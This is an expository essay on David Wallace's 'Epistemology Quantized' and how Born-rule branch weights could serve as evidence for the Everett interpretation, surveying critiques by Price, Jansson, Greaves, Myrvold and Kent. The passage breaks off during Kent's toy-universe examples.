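# Wallace's "Epistemology Quantized" and the testing of quantum theory in a branching universe

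## What a test of quantum theory requires, and why branching threatens it

*Epistemology Quantized* is a paper by the philosopher of physics David Wallace on how we could have evidence for the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs. Wallace posted a preprint in July 2005 and revised it in July 2006, and the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published the paper in December 2006. In the abstract, he proposes a general framework for understanding probability in a physical theory and concludes that, by its standards, the Everett interpretation solves the measurement problem. If he is right, laboratory statistics can support or undermine quantum theory in a branching universe much as they would in one that doesn't branch.

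The measurement problem is a conflict between two laws, both described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*. A quantum system evolves deterministically when left alone, but when someone measures it, it jumps at random to a definite value. Physicists call this jump collapse. The textbook theory does not define what counts as a measurement. A measuring device is itself a physical system, so both laws should govern it, but they cannot both hold. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett III proposed keeping the deterministic law and dropping collapse.

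### One measurement, two branches

An electron has a property called spin, and a measurement of spin along a chosen axis has two possible results, up and down. Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition of the two:

|ψ⟩ = a|up⟩ + b|down⟩

The complex numbers a and b are the amplitudes. A good device records "up" when it meets an up electron and "down" when it meets a down electron. The deterministic law is linear, meaning that it acts on each term of a sum separately, so the same device meeting the superposed electron ends in the state

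a|up⟩|device reads up⟩ + b|down⟩|device reads down⟩

Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, works through this case in more detail. On the textbook account, collapse now deletes one of the terms, but on Everett's account both remain. An experimenter who looks at the dial then joins the superposition, so one experimenter has seen "up" and another has seen "down".

Each term describes a branch, an approximately classical course of events that is effectively isolated from the others. This isolation comes from decoherence, in which a system's interactions with its surroundings suppress interference between the terms. Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, stresses that the splitting is therefore approximate and requires no additional law. As a result, there is no exact number of branches.

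The Born weight of a branch is the squared modulus of its amplitude, so the up branch has weight |a|² and the down branch has weight |b|², and the two add up to 1. An electron prepared as spin-up along a horizontal axis and then measured along the vertical one has a = b = 1/√2, so each branch has weight ½. Other preparations give unequal weights, such as 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. In textbook quantum mechanics, these weights are the probabilities of the results. Participants in the debate accept the arithmetic but disagree about what the weights can mean when both results occur.

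### How evidence bears on a theory of chances

Take first a single world in which quantum mechanics gives each electron a 0.9 chance of coming out up. No set of results contradicts that theory. Ten downs in a row would be astonishing, but the theory allows them. A test therefore has to work by degrees, and the usual account of how it does so is Bayesian. The experimenter has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each theory she takes seriously. When she learns some evidence E she conditionalizes: her new credence in a theory T becomes her old credence in T given E. Bayes' rule expresses that quantity in more usable terms:

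Cr(T | E) = Cr(E | T) × Cr(T) / Cr(E)

The evidence E supports T if it raises her credence in T, which happens when E was more likely given T than overall.

How much a result supports the theory then depends on the likelihood, Cr(E | T). This is still one of the experimenter's own credences, and so far nothing connects it to the chances the theory assigns. David Lewis's Principal Principle provides the connection. Eleanor March's *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?* states that, under this principle, someone who knows that the chance of an event is p should have credence p in that event, provided she has no information about whether it happened. Some such principle is needed for results to support the theory that gave them a high chance, rather than whichever theory the experimenter happened to associate with them.

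For example, an experimenter might divide her credence equally between quantum mechanics, which puts the chance of measuring spin up at 0.9, and a rival theory that puts it at 0.5. She measures ten identically prepared electrons and finds nine up. By the Principal Principle, the likelihood of this result is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, about 0.39, under quantum mechanics and 10 × 0.5¹⁰, about 0.01, under the rival theory. Her credence in quantum mechanics then rises from 0.5 to about 0.975 by Bayes' rule. If she had found five up, it would have dropped to about 0.006.

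More generally, let H be the hypothesis that the chance of up is p. After M ups in N trials, her credence in H is proportional to

pᴹ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴹ × Cr(H)

March points out that as N grows, the posterior distribution becomes sharply peaked around p = M/N, as long as the experimenter did not rule out the right values from the start. This is the Bayesian explanation of why physicists estimate chances by counting.

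David Papineau's *Many Minds are No Worse than One* (1996) describes two practices that give probability its purpose. The inferential link is the practice of counting just described, in which an observed frequency is evidence that the probability is close to it. The decision-theoretic link is the use of probability to guide action. A rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, weighting each possible outcome by its objective probability. March argues that the Principal Principle captures both links.

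Papineau's main claim is that nobody has an agreed justification for either link, even in a single world. The law of large numbers establishes only that if the probability is p, the frequency will very probably be near p, so the inferential link, which runs from frequency to probability, needs a further assumption. It is also not obvious why someone who wants a result should settle for making it probable, since it may still not happen. Papineau therefore thinks that a believer in branching (he discusses a version framed in terms of minds) may simply stipulate that Born weights obey both links, without a good justification, because nobody else has one either.

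This standard is useful for judging the Everett interpretation because it rules out demands that no theory of chance could meet. It is less clear whether the interpretation meets even that standard. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, replies that probability in a single world is less problematic than Papineau allows. On Price's pragmatist view, a probability is a guide to deciding under uncertainty, as a map is a guide to finding water, so there is no mystery in using it to make such decisions. In a branching universe, we must first ask whether an agent who knows that every result will occur is in anything like a state of uncertainty. If she is not, a stipulation about weights has nothing to apply to.

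### What branching does to the test

In an Everettian universe, measuring the ten electrons produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, if we idealise by treating each sequence of results as one branch. Ten of them contain exactly nine ups. Those ten have a combined weight of about 0.39 if the Born weight of up is 0.9, and about 0.01 if it is 0.5, the same numbers as before. But all 1,024 branches exist in both cases. Changing the amplitudes (short of setting one to zero) leaves the same results occurring and changes only their weights, and nobody has yet given the experimenter a reason to think that weights have anything to do with what she should expect to see. Greaves concludes that, until someone interprets the amplitudes, the predictions for any single branch amount to little more than "anything is possible".

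Everett showed mathematically that as the number of trials grows, the combined weight of all the branches whose frequencies deviate from the Born weights shrinks exponentially. Saunders regards this theorem as essential but not sufficient, since those branches still exist and contain observers who will conclude that quantum mechanics is false. Dismissing those observers because their weight is low assumes that low weight means low probability, which is the point at issue. Saunders adds that a large enough single universe also contains observers misled by freak statistics. That seems a fair answer to the complaint that some observers go wrong, but it does not explain why an experimenter should bet against being one of them.

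Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem* (2007), distinguishes two problems that would arise if the theory assigned no weights to branches. The practical problem is how an agent could have reasons for her choices. Suppose she must decide between a disaster on the up branch and a disaster on the down branch. Either way, one branch will have a disaster and the other won't, so she seems to have no grounds for preferring either option. The epistemic problem is how the observed results could support the theory if it implies that they occur on some branch, and implies the same of every other possible string of results.

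Greaves notes that a single-world theory that only listed possible results, without giving them chances, would face the same two problems, so they do not come from branching alone. Any theory that allows many results needs some measure over them, and it is in doubt whether Born weight can play the role of chance.

By 2005 the practical problem had a candidate solution, the Deutsch–Wallace argument that a rational believer in the Everett interpretation must weigh branches by Born weight. This does not settle the epistemic problem, because the agent in the argument is already certain that the Everett interpretation is true. If she conditionalizes, she keeps credence 1 in the theory whatever she observes, so her case cannot show how evidence would affect someone who is still undecided. A test needs an agent who divides her credence among several theories, and the argument in its original form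 does not cover such an agent.

The other gap is that the weights instruct an agent how much to care about each future branch, and it is hard to see how an experimental result could confirm an instruction. Greaves quotes the philosopher David Baker, who objects that the "predictions" of the decision-theoretic approach are prescriptions of this kind and doubts that experiments could confirm or disconfirm them. Adrian Kent makes a related complaint in *One world versus many* (2009). An Everettian cannot say that all observers will see the Born rule confirmed, because some will not. Kent thinks she also cannot say that a given observer will probably see it confirmed, because the theory contains no ordinary notion of probability. He concludes that "if the theory doesn't explain the data, the data don't support the theory."

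The epistemic problem concerns the ordinary evidence for quantum mechanics, the long record of experiments in which observed frequencies have roughly matched the Born rule. A physicist accepts quantum mechanics because of that record and then, for theoretical reasons, reads it as a theory of branching. If the record stops being evidence once she reads the theory that way, she has lost her reason for believing any of it, even though the theory could still be true and is consistent with everything she has seen. In both papers, Greaves warns against confusing this problem with the more familiar one of choosing between the Everett interpretation and other versions of quantum mechanics, such as theories in which collapse is a real physical process. That choice can be made partly on theoretical grounds, and Everett's version has advantages such as economy of assumptions and better prospects of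 a fit with relativity. The rivals also differ in some of their predictions. For instance, Everett's version allows interference between large-scale states, which the collapse theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber forbids.

### Uncertain of what?

Many people on both sides thought the answer depended on what an experimenter should say about the result of a measurement just before she makes it, when she knows the quantum state and knows that she is about to branch.

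On the subjective-uncertainty reading, she should say that up might happen and that down might happen. "Up might happen" is true when up happens on some branch. No branch contains both results, so it is false that up and down might happen together, and she is uncertain which she will see. On the objective-deterministic reading, up *will* happen because it happens on some branch. Down will happen too, so she has nothing to be uncertain about.

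The choice matters because it affects the likelihood in Bayes' rule. If the experimenter can be uncertain, she can have a credence of 0.9 in seeing up, given quantum mechanics, and the calculation for the ten electrons goes through as before, with weights in place of chances. On the objective-deterministic reading, she has credence 1 that up will happen and credence 1 that down will happen, so there seems to be nothing for 0.9 to be her degree of belief in. Worse, a theory that makes every result certain seems bound to be, in March's phrase, "confirmed come what may", in which case experiments cannot test it. There is also a conceptual reason for wanting uncertainty. In *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016), Simon Saunders counts the uncertainty of chance events before they occur among the most important features of chance.

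As Greaves describes the resulting consensus, defenders of the Everett interpretation argued for subjective uncertainty and took the rest to follow, while critics mostly granted that the rest would follow but argued that subjective uncertainty was incoherent. Baker fits this pattern, since he exempted the subjective-uncertainty version from his objection but called that version extremely weak. Wallace sided with the defenders. In the same month as the first preprint of *Epistemology Quantized*, he posted a paper on the meaning of tensed sentences in a branching universe, which he includes in his annotated list of papers, *Probability and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation*. Greaves reports that his case for subjective uncertainty in that paper rests on interpretive charity, the principle that one should interpret speakers so that most of what they ordinarily say is true.

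The experimenter knows all the physical facts about what is coming, and Greaves argued in 2003 that there is no further fact about which of the later observers will be *her*. Price adds that ordinary decision theory never needed such a fact. People on their deathbeds make sensible decisions about futures they will not live to see. They are uncertain about which future is actual, not about which one they will experience. A defence built on what the agent will experience therefore depends on a disputed view of personal identity, and it does not directly cover choices about what happens after her death.

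By 2007 an argument close to Wallace's had persuaded Greaves to accept talk of subjective uncertainty. But Greaves also held that the consensus was wrong about the logic of the defence, because if the practical problem has a solution, so does the epistemic one, on either reading. If so, physicists can decide whether the theory is acceptable before anyone decides how its believers should talk about the future.

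## How Wallace lets branch weights guide belief

Wallace proposes that an experimenter can use the Born weight of a result as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, as legitimately as they could use a chance in a single world. In *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2013), Alastair Wilson divides the problem of probability into three questions: what probability could consist in if every result occurs, why it should equal Born weight, and how statistics could then support the theory. According to Wilson, Wallace claimed in 2006 that anyone who can answer the first two questions has no special difficulty with the third.

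The argument has four steps:

1. A quantity in a physical theory counts as probability if it does the work of probability: it guides rational credences and choices, and observers can estimate it from frequencies.
2. A rational agent who believes the Everett interpretation must weigh branches by Born weight.
3. Born weight is therefore probability in an Everettian universe, in whatever sense chance is probability elsewhere.
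4. An experimenter can therefore use Born weights as likelihoods, and Bayes' rule does the rest.

This division into steps is a reconstruction. Wallace announces the general framework and the favourable verdict on Everett in his abstract, Wilson reports the conclusion about evidence, and Huw Price quotes a passage on the symmetry behind step 2. Step 1 follows Wallace's later book *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), and the inference from step 3 to step 4 is implied, but not stated, in Wilson's report.

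### What a quantity must do to be a probability

A probability has to guide what people believe and do, as well as obey the mathematical rules of probability. Greaves points out that the area of patches on her desk obeys those rules, but she has no use for "the probability of the inkblot".

Lina Jansson, in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, quotes Wallace's 2012 account of how probability guides action. Wallace rejects frequentism, the view that a probability is a relative frequency, partly because it fails to explain why probabilities should guide action. He instead defines probability by its role in rational action and tries to recover the connection with frequencies from there. We define many things by what they do. A heart, for example, is whatever pumps the blood, whether it is made of muscle or plastic. If probability is like this, a critic who says that Born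 weights aren't really probabilities has to name something that probabilities do and Born weights don't.

For choices, Greaves breaks the job down into two claims. One is that a rational agent in a branching universe ranks bets by a weighted average,

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × U(a(s))

Here s runs over the branches, a(s) is the reward that bet a delivers on branch s, U is how much the agent values that reward, and p is some set of weights that add up to 1. The other claim is that p has to be the Born weight if the Everett interpretation is true. Deutsch and Wallace argue for both claims.

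### Two bets with the same final state

The physicist David Deutsch published the original argument in 1999. He described it as deriving a "tends to" from a "does", as quoted in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020). Wallace gave a very short version in a companion paper to *Epistemology Quantized*, and Price reproduces that version in full in *Probability in the Everett World*.

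An atom is in an equal superposition of up and down, and someone is about to measure it. The agent can choose between two games. Game 1 pays a reward if the result is up, and Game 2 pays the same reward if the result is down. After the measurement, the two games leave the world in different states:

Game 1: (1/√2) ( |up⟩|reward⟩ + |down⟩|no reward⟩ )

Game 2: (1/√2) ( |down⟩|reward⟩ + |up⟩|no reward⟩ )

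The agent cares about the reward and not at all about the spin, so she won't mind if someone erases the record of the result once the device has paid out. With erasure, both games end in the same state:

(1/√2) ( |erased⟩|reward⟩ + |erased⟩|no reward⟩ )

If two procedures produce the same physical state, and differ only for a fraction of a second that she doesn't care about, she should be indifferent between them. Since she is also indifferent to the erasure, she should be indifferent between the original games. A prize on the up branch is then worth as much to her as the same prize on the down branch, so she gives each branch a weight of ½.

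This works only because the amplitudes are equal. If up had a Born weight of 0.8, the reward would occur on branches with a total weight of 0.8 in Game 1 but only 0.2 in Game 2, so erasing the record would not make the two states the same.

To handle unequal weights, the argument divides the heavier branch into parts. Suppose up has weight 0.8 and down has weight 0.2. On the up branch, a second device makes a measurement with four equally weighted results that affect nobody's reward. There are now five parts, each with weight 0.2, and by the erasure argument the agent is indifferent to which of them carries a prize. Four of the five belong to up, so up counts for 0.8 in her decisions. The argument assumes that she does not care about the additional branching for its own sake. Wallace calls this premise branching indifference, and Wilson considers it the most problematic one in the argument.

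### Why every result has to happen

People have long tried to derive probabilities from symmetry. A die has six similar faces, so each should have a probability of 1/6. As Jansson quotes him, Wallace objects that symmetry can't fully account for the probabilities of a deterministic die. Someone who knew everything about the throw would know which face would land up and would give it probability 1. Only one face lands up, so something has to break the symmetry.

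The same problem affects the two games if only one result occurs. An agent who learns that the result will be up should choose Game 1, whatever the weights, so a rule that she consider only the weights would be absurd in a single world. In an Everettian universe both results occur, so even an agent who knows the entire quantum state has no fact of that kind. In section 3.6 of the 2005 preprint of *Epistemology Quantized*, in a passage that Price quotes, Wallace says that symmetry arguments work in a branching universe because every result happens, so there is "no breaking of the symmetry".

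The derivation depends on the same feature that is usually thought to make testing impossible. Greaves reports that the same section also claims that the link between weight and credence is *more* defensible than the link between chance and credence. She is sceptical of this stronger claim, and her own defence of the Everett interpretation needs only that the two links be equally good.

### A test with ten measurements

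Suppose an experimenter divides her credence equally between quantum theory, read as a theory of branching, and a one-world rival. Quantum theory gives up a weight of 0.8, while the rival gives it a chance of 0.5. She measures ten identically prepared electrons. If step 3 is right, she treats the weight of a result as its likelihood, and her credences change as follows:

| Ups in ten | Weight under quantum theory | Chance under the rival | New credence in quantum theory |
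| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.044 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.201 | 0.117 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.088 | 0.205 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.246 | 0.10 |

The results can count against quantum theory as well as for it, as a test requires. The arithmetic would be the same if 0.8 were a chance instead of a branch weight.

If quantum theory is true, though, all these results occur. Observers who see six or fewer ups will lower their credence in the true theory. Together they hold about 12% of the weight, but they see 848 of the 1,024 possible sequences of results. After a hundred measurements, the misled observers hold less than 0.1% of the weight but see more than 99.9% of the possible sequences. Someone who counted each sequence equally would conclude that almost all observers are misled.

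### Why Wallace refuses to count branches

Wallace replies that there is no number of branches to count. Decoherence is gradual and never complete, so the number depends on how finely one divides the quantum state. Describing a pointer's position to the nearest millimetre gives a different number from describing it to the nearest micrometre, and the physics doesn't single out either. Branching also happens constantly as stray particles scatter off the apparatus, so one sequence of ten results corresponds to a vast and indefinite number of branches. In a line that Price quotes, Wallace says there is "not even an approximate way" to define the number.

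Weight avoids this problem because when a branch splits, the weights of its parts add up to the original weight. An observer can therefore say that up has weight 0.8 without deciding how finely to divide it. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) notes that Everett proved that any measure of branches preserved by further branching must be the Born weight.

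In *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), Wallace compared three models of branching and concluded that one can derive a probability rule only where branches emerge imprecisely from the underlying physics. He never published the paper and warns readers not to assume that he still endorses it. Price agrees that the Deutsch–Wallace argument would be in trouble if there were a definite number of branches, because giving them equal weight would then be an obvious alternative.

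But we can count the 1,024 sequences, because they are *results*. In a footnote, Price suggests treating all possible results equally, and asks what better reason there could be than that no kind of future occurs "more often" than another. He concedes that there are many ways to divide a measurement into results. If the device also records whether each up arrived in an odd or an even second, there are two kinds of up and one kind of down, and equal treatment favours up. Price mentions Peter Lewis's suggestion that the agent could avoid this by giving every result a weight of 1, since all of them are certain to occur. But an experimenter who used those weights as likelihoods could learn nothing about the amplitudes from her results.

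Calling a weight of 12% small begs the question if the smallness is supposed to be the reason for trusting weights. The 2018 *Analysis* makes this criticism of the attempt to derive probability from Everett's theorem about frequencies. Wallace can avoid the circularity because he calls low-weight branches negligible only after arguing that a rational agent must weigh branches by their weights. His reasoning therefore depends entirely on that earlier step, the Deutsch–Wallace argument.

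Some critics think the circularity starts earlier. In *One world versus many*, Kent develops a worry raised by the physicist Wojciech Zurek, objecting that Wallace already applies the Born rule when he picks out the branches and so derives the rule only by assuming it. A defender can answer that small amplitudes matter there because removing them barely changes the physical state, not because they are improbable. It is hard to settle whether "barely" can be defined without relying on probability, and the objection does seem to weaken any claim to have derived the rule without assumptions.

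### Price's Heretic

Price attacks the two-game argument directly. He imagines an agent called Heretic, who agrees that the atom is in an equal superposition but weighs the branches as if it were in the state

(1/√3) |up⟩ + √(2/3) |down⟩

She therefore assigns one third to up and two thirds to down. Heretic has a systematic policy of applying a fixed mathematical operation to the true quantum state and reading off the Born weights of the result. Howard Barnum pointed out to Price that only trivial operations of this kind preserve the right answers when a result is certain or impossible. Price replies that Heretic can exempt those cases from the policy.

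Heretic prefers Game 2, and the erasure doesn't change her mind. She is equally happy to win either way, but she thinks she is twice as likely to win by Game 2. Price concludes that we can call her irrational only if we already assume that Born weights should govern choice, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

She rejects the step from "same final state" to "indifferent". Price calls this step *same-state rational indifference*, the principle that a rational agent should be indifferent between two options that lead to the same global state. He thinks it proves too much. After Game 1, the winner and the loser both live in the same global state, so if only that state matters, he argues, the agent should be indifferent between winning and losing and has no reason to bet at all.

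This second criticism seems weaker, because the principle compares the acts available to the agent before the game, and "being the winner" is not one of them. She can rank acts by the total state they produce even though each of her successors cares very much which branch they are on. Heretic is harder to dismiss. Price considers avoiding the global state by comparing the games branch by branch, so that winning Game 1 is as good as winning Game 2 and losing Game 1 is as bad as losing Game 2. That comparison makes the games equal only if up and down deserve the same weight, so Wallace needs the global principle.

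### Wallace's axioms and Jansson's criticism

In *How to Prove the Born Rule* (2010), Wallace turned the argument into a theorem with explicit axioms. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), which examines only the formal side, finds the proof mostly correct but in need of a few repairs, such as an extra axiom for the case where all rewards are equally good. The serious disagreement is about whether rationality requires the axioms.

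The axiom of *state supervenience* excludes Heretic. Under this axiom, an agent's preferences between acts depend only on the physical state in which those acts leave her branch. Suppose acts U and V are available in one possible starting state, ψ, and acts U′ and V′ are available in another, ψ′. If Uψ = U′ψ′ and Vψ = V′ψ′, then an agent who prefers U to V in ψ must prefer U′ to V′ in ψ′.

Jansson quotes two defences of the axiom from the 2012 book. The first is that an agent who spends her winnings only after all the games are over has no reason to care what happens during them. Wallace finds this unsatisfactory because it appeals to intuition. He prefers the second, which is that branching has no real structure beyond a certain fineness of grain, so the details of how a state came about can matter only through their coarse effects.

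That argument works against an agent who cares about the microscopic route to her reward. But Heretic cares whether the device read "up" or "down", which is a macroscopic fact until the record is erased. Wallace could shorten the interval so that the erasure happens before decoherence has separated the branches, and Heretic would then have no up branch to undervalue. She could reply, however, that her rule applies only where branches form.

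Jansson argues that Wallace faces a dilemma. If he assumes nothing about probability, state supervenience is not a requirement of rationality. If he does assume something, the axiom may be defensible, but he can no longer use it to derive probability without presupposing it. She begins with a single-world agent, Cyra, who watches a chancy coin land heads 900 times in 1,000 and prefers to bet on heads. Had it landed tails 900 times, she would have preferred tails, even with an identical set-up. Cyra can rationally let her preference depend on the record because, although she knows that identical set-ups have identical chances, she doesn't know what the chances are.

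Her Everettian counterpart, Everley, knows the quantum state and accepts the Everett interpretation. She has measured 1,000 equal superpositions and recorded "plus" 900 times and the other result 100 times. The theory guarantees that branches like hers exist. Everley sets her credence in seeing plus next time at 0.9, although its branch weight is 0.5. On a branch with ordinary statistics, the same policy would lead her to bet much as Wallace recommends. The policy violates state supervenience because her preferences depend on past records as well as on the state her acts will leave her in.

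The natural response is that someone who knows a coin is fair should not expect heads next time, however many heads she has just seen. Jansson accepts this for the coin but says it depends on already knowing the chances. Everley knows the weights, but the theorem has to establish that weights should play the role of chances.

Jansson seems right that state supervenience is not a neutral rule of consistency. But Everley's position is odder than Cyra's. Cyra's record is evidence about a chance that she doesn't know. Everley knows the whole quantum state, so she can learn from her record only if the state leaves open some fact about the correct weighting. Jansson suggests that the pattern on Everley's own branch could supply such a fact, as it does in theories that identify chances with the best summary of what happens. But the next measurement will give her one successor who sees plus and another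 who sees minus, each with weight 0.5. Jansson says that Everley is "better served" by following her record. That is true only of the successor who sees plus, and deciding which successor should count for more requires a weighting. Wallace needed to show from neutral premises that his opponents are irrational, but neither side can show this about the other.

Wallace's fallback, which Jansson also quotes, is that Everettians can take the link between weight and credence as a basic principle, much as one-world physicists take the link between chance and credence. Wallace admits that this is unattractive, since it is strange for a law of physics to specify how much people should care about branches, but he thinks one-world theories have the same problem. Price objects that the fallback lacks content. In a single world, actual frequencies give some meaning to the claim that a set of chances is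 correct, whereas in a branching universe every frequency occurs. This difference is real, but even in a single world, inferring chances from frequencies requires an assumption that, as Papineau argued, nobody has justified.

The ten-measurement test requires only a link between branch weight and credence, not a derivation of that link, so it can still work even if Jansson's criticism is correct. Section 3.6 also claims that there is better reason to let weight guide credence than to let chance do so. This claim does depend on the derivation, and Wallace has not justified it without neutral support for state supervenience.

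## Updating when branching itself is in doubt

The experimenter with ten electrons applied Bayes' rule using a branch weight for one theory and a chance for the other. It is not obvious that she may mix the two, because on the objective-deterministic reading a weight measures only how much she should care about a branch she knows will exist.

In the 2005 preprint of *Epistemology Quantized*, as quoted by Greaves, Wallace objected that her earlier analogue of Bayesian updating assumed that we live in a branching universe, so it was "unclear at best" how it could help with evidence for the Everett interpretation itself. She takes him to be suggesting that only subjective uncertainty can fill this gap. In her 2007 paper, she responds by considering an agent whose credence in the Everett interpretation is between 0 and 1, and she does not rely on subjective uncertainty.

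### One measure over all the histories

In Greaves's framework, a history is one complete path through a universe. A one-world universe contains a single history, while a branching universe contains many, which overlap until they split. Suppose the experimenter is considering three theories about her next electron. Stochastic quantum mechanics, on which collapse is real, assigns spin-up a chance of 0.8, Everettian quantum mechanics assigns it a weight of 0.8, and a one-world rival assigns it a chance of 0.5. Each theory allows two outcomes, so she has six histories to consider, but only five possible worlds, because both Everettian histories belong to the same world.

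Before she measures, her credences apply to worlds. She might have a credence of 0.2 in each version of quantum mechanics and 0.6 in the rival. But she has no credence in the Everettian up history as opposed to the Everettian down history, since if either is real, both are. Greaves therefore introduces a second measure, *quasi-credence*, which covers histories. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Given a theory on which A has chance x, the quasi-credence in A is x.
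- Given a theory on which A occurs with branch weight x, the quasi-credence in A is x.

The condition on chances is the Principal Principle, and the condition on weights is what Deutsch and Wallace argue for. The agent ranks her options by expected utility as before, but averages over all histories using quasi-credence. Quasi-credence is ordinary credence within a one-world theory, while within a branching theory it is what Greaves calls a caring measure, the weight the agent gives each future branch when she chooses.

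To update on a result, the experimenter deletes every history that lacks it and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Greaves calls this rule Extended Conditionalization. In the example, it gives these numbers:

| History | Before | After seeing up | After seeing down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic, up | 0.16 | 0.258 | 0 |
| Stochastic, down | 0.04 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Everettian, up | 0.16 | 0.258 | 0 |
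| Everettian, down | 0.04 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Rival, up | 0.30 | 0.484 | 0 |
| Rival, down | 0.30 | 0 | 0.789 |

The two versions of quantum mechanics rise and fall together, so any result that supports one supports the other equally.

Greaves also has to explain why a rational agent would follow this rule. The experimenter can decide in advance what to believe if she sees up and what to believe if she sees down. But she will not be able to tell whether the universe has branched, so her plan for each result has to be the same whether it has or not.

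Greaves then adapts two standard defences of conditionalization, starting with the Dutch book argument. If an agent plans to update in any other way, a bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her a series of bets that she considers fair at the time but that together guarantee her a loss. The argument depends only on the numbers that govern which bets she accepts, which are her quasi-credences, so it works for branching theories too. The second defence, which Greaves developed with Wallace in 2006, considers the value of being in a good state of belief instead of money. Conditionalization maximises the expectation of that value. In a branching universe, this expectation is a weighted average over the agent's successors, so conditionalization favours good beliefs on the branches she cares about most.

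This completes Greaves's argument that if the practical problem has a solution, so does the epistemic one. She assumes for the sake of argument that the practical problem has a solution.

### What the measure should cover

Greaves's most contestable step comes early, when she puts the measure over histories. She extends the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the measure is over "states", meaning whatever the agent is uncertain about. Histories fit that description when no theory under consideration involves branching, but not when one does, because an agent who is sure of the branching theory and knows which branch she is on isn't uncertain about anything.

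She could instead put the measure over the situations she might now be in. The consequence of an act would then be a whole branching future, such as ice cream on a branch of weight 0.8 and nuclear war on a branch of weight 0.2. Savage's theory lets people value consequences as they please, so she could judge such a future by its worst branch or ignore the weights. Greaves accepts that "the Everett interpretation is sunk" if this is the only defensible way to extend the theory.

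She defends this by arguing that Savage was right about agents who are merely uncertain, and Deutsch and Wallace were right about agents who are certain of branching, so it would be odd if someone in between had to abandon the measure over branches. She admits that this argument is not conclusive. The extension seems fair if one accepts both starting points, but a critic who thinks the measure should not cover branches even for a convinced Everettian has no reason to accept it for an undecided agent.

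### Learning weights from frequencies

Greaves then worked with the philosopher Wayne Myrvold on an account that does not rely on the Deutsch–Wallace argument. In *Everett and evidence* (2008), they argue that an account of the evidence for quantum mechanics must not presuppose any branching theory, because that evidence is what is at stake. In *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem* (2007), a talk on the joint work, Greaves explains that they borrow the decision theory of Savage and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which involves no physics, and apply it to branches.

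They begin with conditions on an agent's preferences among bets. One is transitivity, which says that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Others include dominance and continuity. Dominance says roughly that she should not prefer a bet that does worse on some branches and better on none. Continuity prevents one extreme outcome from determining her choice however small its weight. An agent who satisfies all the conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility under some measure, though nothing so far restricts which measure it is.

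An agent can use repeated trials to narrow down an unknown branch weight. A series of trials is *exchangeable* for her if she cares only how many come out up, not in what order, so that she would pay the same for a bet on up-up-down as for a bet on down-up-up. De Finetti proved that if an agent treats an indefinitely long series as exchangeable, she bets as if every trial had the same unknown probability p of coming out up and she had distributed her credence over the possible values of p. In a branching universe, p corresponds to the unknown branch weight.

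Suppose she starts with a uniform distribution, treating all weights between 0 and 1 alike. After eight ups in ten trials, the density of her quasi-credence is proportional to p⁸(1 − p)². Her betting rate for the next trial, meaning the most she would pay for a prize of 1 on the up branch, is the average of p under that distribution:

∫ p⁹(1 − p)² dp / ∫ p⁸(1 − p)² dp = (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 9/12

Before the first trial, she would have paid 1/2. After 80 ups in 100, she would pay 81/102, or about 0.79. Her counterpart on a branch with two ups in ten would pay 3/12. Each comes to bet as if the weight were close to the frequency on her own branch.

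If the weight of up were 0.8, Wallace's agent, who knows the quantum state, would bet at 0.8 throughout. Greaves and Myrvold's agent need not know the state or have heard of quantum mechanics. Saunders, in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, treats the two approaches as complementary. Wallace explains why credence should follow the weights once we know them, while Greaves and Myrvold explain how experiments could have led us to believe in such weights. Their account supports Wallace's conclusion about evidence with a different argument, without refuting his.

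### Kent's toy universes

Adrian Kent's *One world versus many* criticizes both this account and Wallace's later decision-theoretic axioms. Kent denies that rationality requires Greaves and Myrvold's conditions. He describes a "future self elitist", who ranks bets by how well her most fortunate successor does and so violates continuity. She would be a reckless gambler in a single world, but in a branching universe she knows that her most fortunate successor will exist, and Kent considers her strategy coherent. He warns that if the conditions describe only one reasonable attitude among several, people with other attitudes might confirm incompatible theories from the same data.

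His main argument uses classical universes that contain a machine with a red button. Pressing the button deletes the universe and creates successors that differ in whether 0 or 1 is written on a tape. The inhabitants know this, and their bets on the next number redistribute goods among their successors.

In the *weightless* universe, the branches have no weights, but the inhabitants are convinced that the branches do. After N presses there are 2ᴺ branches, and the inhabitants of each one conclude that the weights match their own frequencies. They know that others have seen different frequencies, but branches like theirs carry nearly all the importance according to the weights they have inferred, so they dismiss the rest. All of them become confident in weights that do not exist. Someone in a lawless single world could also infer a nonexistent probability, but Kent points out that this person's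 theory would at least describe all the data in the universe.

The *decorative-weight* universe is the same except that its creators write a number p in the sky of each 0 branch and 1 − p in the sky of each 1 branch. The numbers add up to 1 and have no other significance. This universe therefore has weights, but they give nobody a reason to bet or believe anything.

Kent also imagines inhabitants who want to give all their successors equal importance but do not know how many each result will have. The numbers in the sky provide the only consistent rule they can apply. He concludes that a rule does not become rationally compelling just because it is the only one available. This is a reason to be wary of arguing that we must use weights because we cannot count branches.

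The last two universes distinguish two roles a weight might play. In the *replicating* universe, each press creates three copies with a 0 and one with a 1, although the inhabitants represent each result as a single branch. Most copies will have seen zeros about three quarters of the time, so most inhabitants who infer weights from frequencies will arrive at ¾ for 0 and ¼ for 1. Kent thinks these weights might help explain what people observe, provided someone could make sense of the "chance of finding oneself" in a given copy.

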